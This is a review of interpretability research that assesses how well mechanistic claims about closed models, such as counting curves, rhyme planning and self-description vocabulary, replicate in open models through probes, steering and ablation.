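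The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, with 95% of its variation in six dimensions. A linear probe, which uses a single direction, still predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). A replicator who used only that probe would have missed the curve.

In one prompt, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues propose that it works this out as follows.

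1. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A head then responds most when the line is almost full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left.
2. Later layers represent the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions.
3. A flat boundary in this space separates words that fit from words that don't.

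On this account, the curve is useful because a model can't rotate a quantity stored along a single line. The vectors for 150 counts on one line would also have to be either very close together or very different in length.

To test the account, they changed the model's count from 42 to some other number c by swapping the average activations:

a′ = a − μ(42) + μ(c).

If the account is right, the model should stop breaking the line once c falls to about 40, because ten characters would then be left. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

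Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to find a way to disrupt the model's prediction. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to computer code. When the string was inserted into the aluminum prompt, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mostly related to code. This experiment tests the proposed role of the attention heads more than the curve, but few geometric explanations have led to such a specific new prediction.

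The main weakness is that only Anthropic can repeat these interventions in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues published diagrams of the features involved in line-breaking in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, which outsiders could use as a starting point. Even a Pythia model with 70 million parameters can predict line breaks, so researchers could also look for the curve in the PolyPythias runs and test whether it has the same function in each run.

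### The same shapes in several model families

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared candidate shapes for the representations of dates and times across more models in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They gave the models short texts about three people and asked, for example, who was born first. For each candidate shape, they found the linear projection of the activations that fitted it best and measured the fit on held-out examples.

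Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. When the models were asked who was born in a particular season, the same dates formed clusters. The best shape was usually the same in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and in Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. But different shapes often had close scores, and the team had to resample the data 500 times to choose the best one.

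The evidence that models use these shapes is weaker. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding noise to the subspace containing the shape reduced accuracy on three tasks, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. But the noise also makes the dates harder to tell apart, so this test has the same weakness as removing the grid.

Accuracy also tended to be higher when the shapes fit better, with a rank correlation of 0.51. The p-value implies only 21 observations, all from three Llama models. The tasks also differ in how well any shape fits. On the team's scale, the fit was above 6 for seasons and about 3 for durations, so the correlation may partly reflect which tasks are easier. The relationship did not appear in the Qwen and Gemma models, which formed the same shapes but answered no better than chance.

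### When a model works out that the rules have changed

A stronger test of a difference claim compares successes and failures on the same task. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, had 11 Llama and Qwen models learn whether "left" or "right" was correct for each of four nonsense words. From time to time, all four answers reversed without warning. Only a model that had learned that the answers reverse together, rather than learning each word separately, could use one reversed answer to correct the other three before seeing them again.

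They counted a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the first new word after the initial sign of a reversal. This standard is strict, because with 12 reversals a model would have to be right at least ten times. Only 16.2% of sessions passed.

Zeng and Wang then tested whether the model represented the current set of rules in the same way for every word. Suppose the activations for "baf" under the two sets of rules are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and those for "teq" are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Both words shift by (1, 0), so a classifier trained to tell the two sets of rules apart on "baf" also works on "teq". If the two points for "teq" were swapped, the shifts would point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and the classifier would get both "teq" points wrong.

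| Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the rules | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Identifying the rules for words not used in training the classifier | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| How parallel the shifts are | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Identifying the word | 0.992 | 0.994 |

The first three measures are higher in successful sessions, while the fourth hardly changes. The difference is therefore specific to the rules and not a general improvement in the model's representations. This is evidence linking variation in geometry to success on one fixed task, which the other studies of curves and shapes do not provide.

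The difference has two other possible explanations. Larger models inferred more often and tended to represent the rules more clearly, so comparing sessions from different models partly compares large models with small ones. Also, a model that hasn't detected a reversal will still represent the old rules. Its activations will then look disorganised when researchers sort them by the new rules, even if they represent the old ones clearly.

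Zeng and Wang tested whether the geometry affects inference by training the models only to make the shifts more parallel. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Accuracy on the first new word rose by 0.206 when they trained the higher layers and by 0.048, which was not significant, when they trained the lower ones. But this training used the correct rules, responses and outcomes as labels, so it may have helped simply by teaching the models to identify which rules applied. Training with the same labels to separate the two sets of rules, without making the shifts parallel, would show whether the geometry itself matters.

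### Does the model compute with the curve?

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that activation geometry constrains what a model does. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* attributes both loops in the weekday task to the training data, but notes that the two loops didn't have to match. For the grids, Wurgaft and colleagues argue that training can't have supplied the structure, so the activations must shape the output. They acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate outputs directly, and leave intermediate steps in a computation to future work.

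These results support the claim that Llama uses an activation's position on the loop, because moving the activation around the loop changes the answer in the expected order. The results don't show that Llama adds four days to Monday by moving around a circle, since the loop at layer 28 may only represent an answer that earlier layers have already computed. Straight-line steering could also fail only because it gives later layers activations unlike any they normally process.

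Researchers could separate these explanations by moving activations the same distance off the curve in different directions. Moving towards the centre of the loop makes the days harder to tell apart, while moving at right angles to the loop's plane produces equally unfamiliar activations but keeps the days distinct. If only the first move disrupts the answers, position on the loop is what matters. If both do, much of the advantage of manifold steering may come from avoiding unfamiliar activations.

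The line-breaking study comes closest to showing that a model computes with a curve, because it identifies the heads that read the curve and what they compare it with. But this evidence comes from one team and one closed model. The reversal-learning results and the reverse test of manifold steering also each come from a single team.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) partly checks the forward test from outside Goodfire. It develops a version that does not need labelled averages or a shape chosen in advance. This version reached the intended answer in all four tasks of an arithmetic benchmark, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only in tasks with fewer possible answers.

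## From behaviour seen in closed models to mechanisms in open ones

Outsiders can't read or change the activations of a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have to look for a reported mechanism in an open model, as some have done with the emotion vectors. If they don't find it, the open model may be too small, their tools may differ from those used originally, or the original claim may be wrong. They also need to check that the open model shows the behaviour, because what users see in a closed system may come partly from hidden instructions or filters rather than the model's weights.

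### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A model could improvise such a line, writing most of it and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write towards it.

To find out, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a tool that approximates a model's feed-forward steps with a long list of features (30 million in theirs), only a few of which are active at once. They traced the word Claude wrote back to the features that had contributed to it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between the two lines, before Claude had written any of the second line. They suppressed those features and injected one for "green" from another poem. This intervention had an effect only at the newline. In their test on 25 poems, Claude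 ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

If we count each poem once, the 95% interval around that 70% runs from about 50% to 84%, so a replication that redirected 55% of lines would be consistent with the original result. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of their poems. They suggest that the transcoder misses some features or that Claude doesn't always plan.

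Jacopin divides the result into three claims:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the newline, several words before the rhyme.
3. Features at the newline represent the planned word before the model writes the line.

The first claim could be true of a model that improvises, if the one effective position comes just before the rhyme. The other two claims make the result evidence of planning.

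### The stress test in small models

Jacopin tested the claims in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders. The first claim held in all seven set-ups, but just before the rhyme word and usually without changing the text. Steering at the newline never affected the rhyme.

The features differed in kind from those in the original study. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a word that Claude had written, which can reveal a feature that represents "rabbit" without directly making the model write it. Jacopin had no tool that could do this with these transcoders on one consumer graphics card, and instead searched for features that directly raise the probability of rhyming words. Such features naturally work best just before the model writes the word. They were also inactive at the final token in all seven set-ups, so trying to suppress them there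 removed nothing and only pushed the activation in another direction.

The prompts in this first test ended just before the rhyme, leaving the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin ran a second test in which the prompt ended at the newline and the model wrote the whole last line. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the newline made 703 of 720 lines begin with "around", compared with none at baseline. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended in the poem's own rhyme.

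The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 by the measure Jacopin had fixed in advance, but that count includes lines that repeat "around". When Jacopin excluded lines in which the word had already appeared, the number instead fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but even 38 of 720 lines is about 5%, far below 70%.

The last test used no transcoder, so a poor choice of features could not explain a failure. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which sets the rhyme for the fourth. Copying the newline's activation from one poem to the other at every layer moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline (p = 0.12). Gemma rhymes in only about 28% of these lines without intervention, so a perfect transfer would have moved roughly 360, still far more than 11. The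 newline activations of paired poems did differ, with cosine similarities as low as 0.925, so the newline contains some information about the preceding word that Gemma doesn't use for the rhyme.

This test covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of such lines. It also left the last word of the third line in place, so Gemma could still retrieve it from there. The test is therefore good evidence that the newline doesn't control the rhyme in this model, but it doesn't rule out a plan based on information stored elsewhere.

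Jacopin calls the overall result a boundary condition, not a refutation. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models, and planning at the newline may begin at some size in between.

### Planning in larger open models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They traced features backwards from the output, as in the original study, but with a simpler transcoder for each layer. They count something as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to that word (backward planning).

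Their clearest results come from sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to produce "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases the model had got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help.

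Small models could often compute the answer but did not use it in time. In an animal-counting task, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", gave much weaker results, with few active planning features.

Jacopin cites Hanna and Ameisen's study as a reproduction of rhyme planning, but its results on couplets are mixed. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. But the new second lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models seldom plan far ahead.

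Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more evidence of planning with a simpler method. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they computed difference-of-means vectors between first lines with different rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", and added a vector at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line steered the rhyme in all 23 models, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Adding it at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

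Evidence of planning has to come from the words before the rhyme. Changing the activation at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan. That activation contains the sound of the word, so changing it may be like replacing "brick" with "rain" in the prompt. A model that selects its rhyme only at the end of the second line would also rhyme with the changed word.

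Maar and colleagues therefore deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. The lines had therefore been written to suit their rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could find the rhyme there regardless of what the second line contained. This may be why they saw so little backward planning.

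The planning may still cover only a few words. In Gemma 2 9B, steering changed the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to one ending in "sun and rain". In four such examples, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect on the first word that differed. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the prediction only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found features in their largest model that prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

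*Where's the Plan?* tests separately whether models represent a coming rhyme and whether they use that representation. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the newline in all three model families, and more clearly in larger models. But in activation patching, only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information, while the other models kept using the rhyme word before the newline. In Gemma 3 27B, control of the rhyme passes from that word to the newline at around layer 30, and five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect.

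| Study | Models | Where an intervention changed the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Just before the rhyme word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | End of the first line, in the larger models |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Last word of the first line in all; newline mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
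| *Where's the Plan?* | Three families | Rhyme word in most; newline in Gemma 3 27B |

Jacopin's second claim therefore holds in at least one open model, according to evidence from two separate teams. Size can't be the only condition, because Qwen3 32B is larger than both Gemma models and showed no strong effect at the newline. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to only the newline or only the word before it, the model still rhymed and planned well, but it failed when they blocked both. They note that the original study did not analyse Claude's activations at the last word of the first line, so Claude may have a similar backup.

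The third claim has much less support. Lindsey and colleagues reported a plan for a particular word, but most of the open-model evidence concerns a rhyme sound. In a test on a single prompt, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme, and could change a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B.

Anthropic could distinguish between the remaining explanations by adding steering vectors of the kind Maar and colleagues used to Claude 3.5 Haiku at both positions. If simple steering also worked at Claude's newline, the choice of tools would not explain the failures in small models.

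### Words for self-description

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) started with behaviour in three closed models: Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. Dadfar asked each model for 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", and invited it to invent words for them. Over 145 runs, words such as "loop", "shimmer" and "pulse" appeared in all three models. Every run with a neutral prompt ended on a word like "wondering", but when the model was told it had no inner life, 91% of runs ended on a mechanical word such as "process".

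The open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 32B also produce self-referential vocabulary. The 70-billion-parameter Llama produced 13.8 self-referential words per 1,000 characters with the neutral prompt and 10.5 with the denying prompt. The effect is in the same direction as in the closed models, although Dadfar measured it by word density in the open models and by the final word in the closed ones.

To test causation in Llama, Dadfar took the model's activations at the word "glint" when it was describing itself and subtracted its activations at the same word in descriptions of scenery. Adding the resulting direction raised the density of self-referential words from 13.8 to 16.6 with the neutral prompt and from 10.5 to 13.6 with the denying one. In the smaller Llama, five random directions produced detached, analytical text instead. So the direction affects how Llama writes about itself, but it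 may simply favour a certain vocabulary, and two of the steered passages in the paper contain the word "glint".

Dadfar's main claim is that the words describe what is happening inside the model. In 50 unsteered Llama runs, the runs with more "loop" words also had activations whose size was more similar from one token to the next, with a correlation of 0.44. In 25 texts about things like roller coasters, which use such words far more often, the correlation was 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the match is specific to self-description, but comparing the two correlations directly gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Use of the word "pull", the prompt's name for each numbered observation, had a correlation of 0.40 with the same measure. A repetitive list could produce both the "loop" and "pull" correlations without the model observing anything about itself.

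In Qwen, Dadfar did not compute a direction or steer the model, so the evidence is only correlational. Some of the correlations are stronger. The number of "mirror" words had a correlation of 0.62 with slow swings in activation size during self-description and −0.09 in other texts, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But this result pairs a different word with a different measure. Dadfar sees the same principle in both models, but a principle that allows any word to match any measure is easy to confirm. A stricter replication would fix one pairing in advance and test it in a third model.

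Neither open model can show whether the words track anything inside Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, as Dadfar acknowledges.

### Different ways of not complying

Jalal-Kamali compared six models on requests that put pressure on their values or asked them to reveal or hide their reasoning. The study examined the internals of only one, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. When users pressed GPT-5 for its reasoning, it gave the answer but withheld the reasoning on 99 of 100 items. The other five models, including Llama, never did this.

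The study therefore can't trace the mechanism behind GPT-5's behaviour, so it examines a behaviour that Llama does show. Llama responded to 42 of 100 mildly unkind requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 60, and the other four models for at most 5.

A probe on Llama's activations just before it responded predicted whether it would ask a question with an accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. Some of that accuracy came from the prompts, since ambiguous requests tend to lead to questions. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which had not written any of the responses, reached 0.72 on the same prompts. The larger model's activations therefore contain additional predictive information, although this may partly be because they represent the ambiguity more accurately.

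Steering gave stronger evidence. As the steering strength increased from −12 to +12, the share of clarifying questions on 50 test items rose steadily from 0% to 86%, and it was 40% without steering. This result and the two ablations, which each cut the behaviour by more than half, are good evidence for the use claim in Llama. They give no reason to think that Claude Opus has the same direction, because two models can ask clarifying questions for different reasons.

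The original answers came from a commercial service running a modified version of Llama, while the interventions used the public weights. Jalal-Kamali also compared the two versions without steering, a check that other studies of hosted models should copy. Of 50 answers from the public weights, 48 received the same label as the hosted ones, so the two versions behave alike on this task.

| Behaviour in closed models | Does the open model show it? | Test inside the open model |
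|---|---|---|
| Self-referential vocabulary | Yes, in Llama and Qwen | Steering in Llama, correlation in Qwen |
| Withholding reasoning (GPT-5) | No, 0 of 100 in Llama | None |
| Asking for clarification (Claude Opus) | Yes, 42 of 100 in Llama | Probe, steering and ablation |

### Missing details that make a fair replication impossible

Lindsey and colleagues gave no numerical steering strength. In Jacopin's set-ups, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25, and in one the effect shrank steadily as the strength increased. A replicator who picks one value may report a failure that another value would have avoided. Trying many values and reporting the best gives the replication a greater chance of success than the original had, if the original used only one.

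To reproduce a steering experiment in a different model, another team needs to know how large the steering strength is relative to the activations, which are much larger in some models than in others. Jalal-Kamali reports that the typical activation in the steered layer has a length of 12.1, so a strength of 12 adds a vector about as long as the activation itself.

The original rhyme study also gave no baseline probabilities, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the intervention added. They also cannot tell how much the effect depended on which feature was injected. In one of Jacopin's Qwen set-ups, switching to another feature from the same transcoder changed the increase in the word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, though the probability stayed below 1% even then.

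Even experiments on open models are hard to replicate if the description is incomplete. Dadfar describes computing the "glint" direction once, in the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and using it in all later experiments. But that vector has 4,096 numbers, while an activation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama has 8,192, so experiments on the larger model must have required another vector. Dadfar also added the direction near the start of each network, far from the layer where it was measured. Anyone repeating the experiments has to guess how the second vector was made and whether the change of layer matters.

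A replication can depart from the original procedure even when that procedure is published. Jacopin repeated Maar and colleagues' steering in three models, at a layer about 80% of the way through each network, and found that it halved the rate of rhyming in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it in Gemma 2 2B. Maar and colleagues describe choosing the best layer for each pair of rhymes, and found that steering at the last word usually works in earlier layers. They also measured how often the intended new rhyme appeared, rather than how often the model rhymed at all. Because of these differences, Jacopin's result is weak evidence against theirs.

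Small errors in code can produce false evidence of a mechanism as well as hide a real one. An earlier version of Jacopin's software read activations from the wrong point in each layer and showed three rhyme features as active at the final token. All three were exactly zero at the correct point. Jacopin found the mistake by checking whether the transcoder could reconstruct the model's activations, which outsiders can't do for a closed model with a private transcoder.
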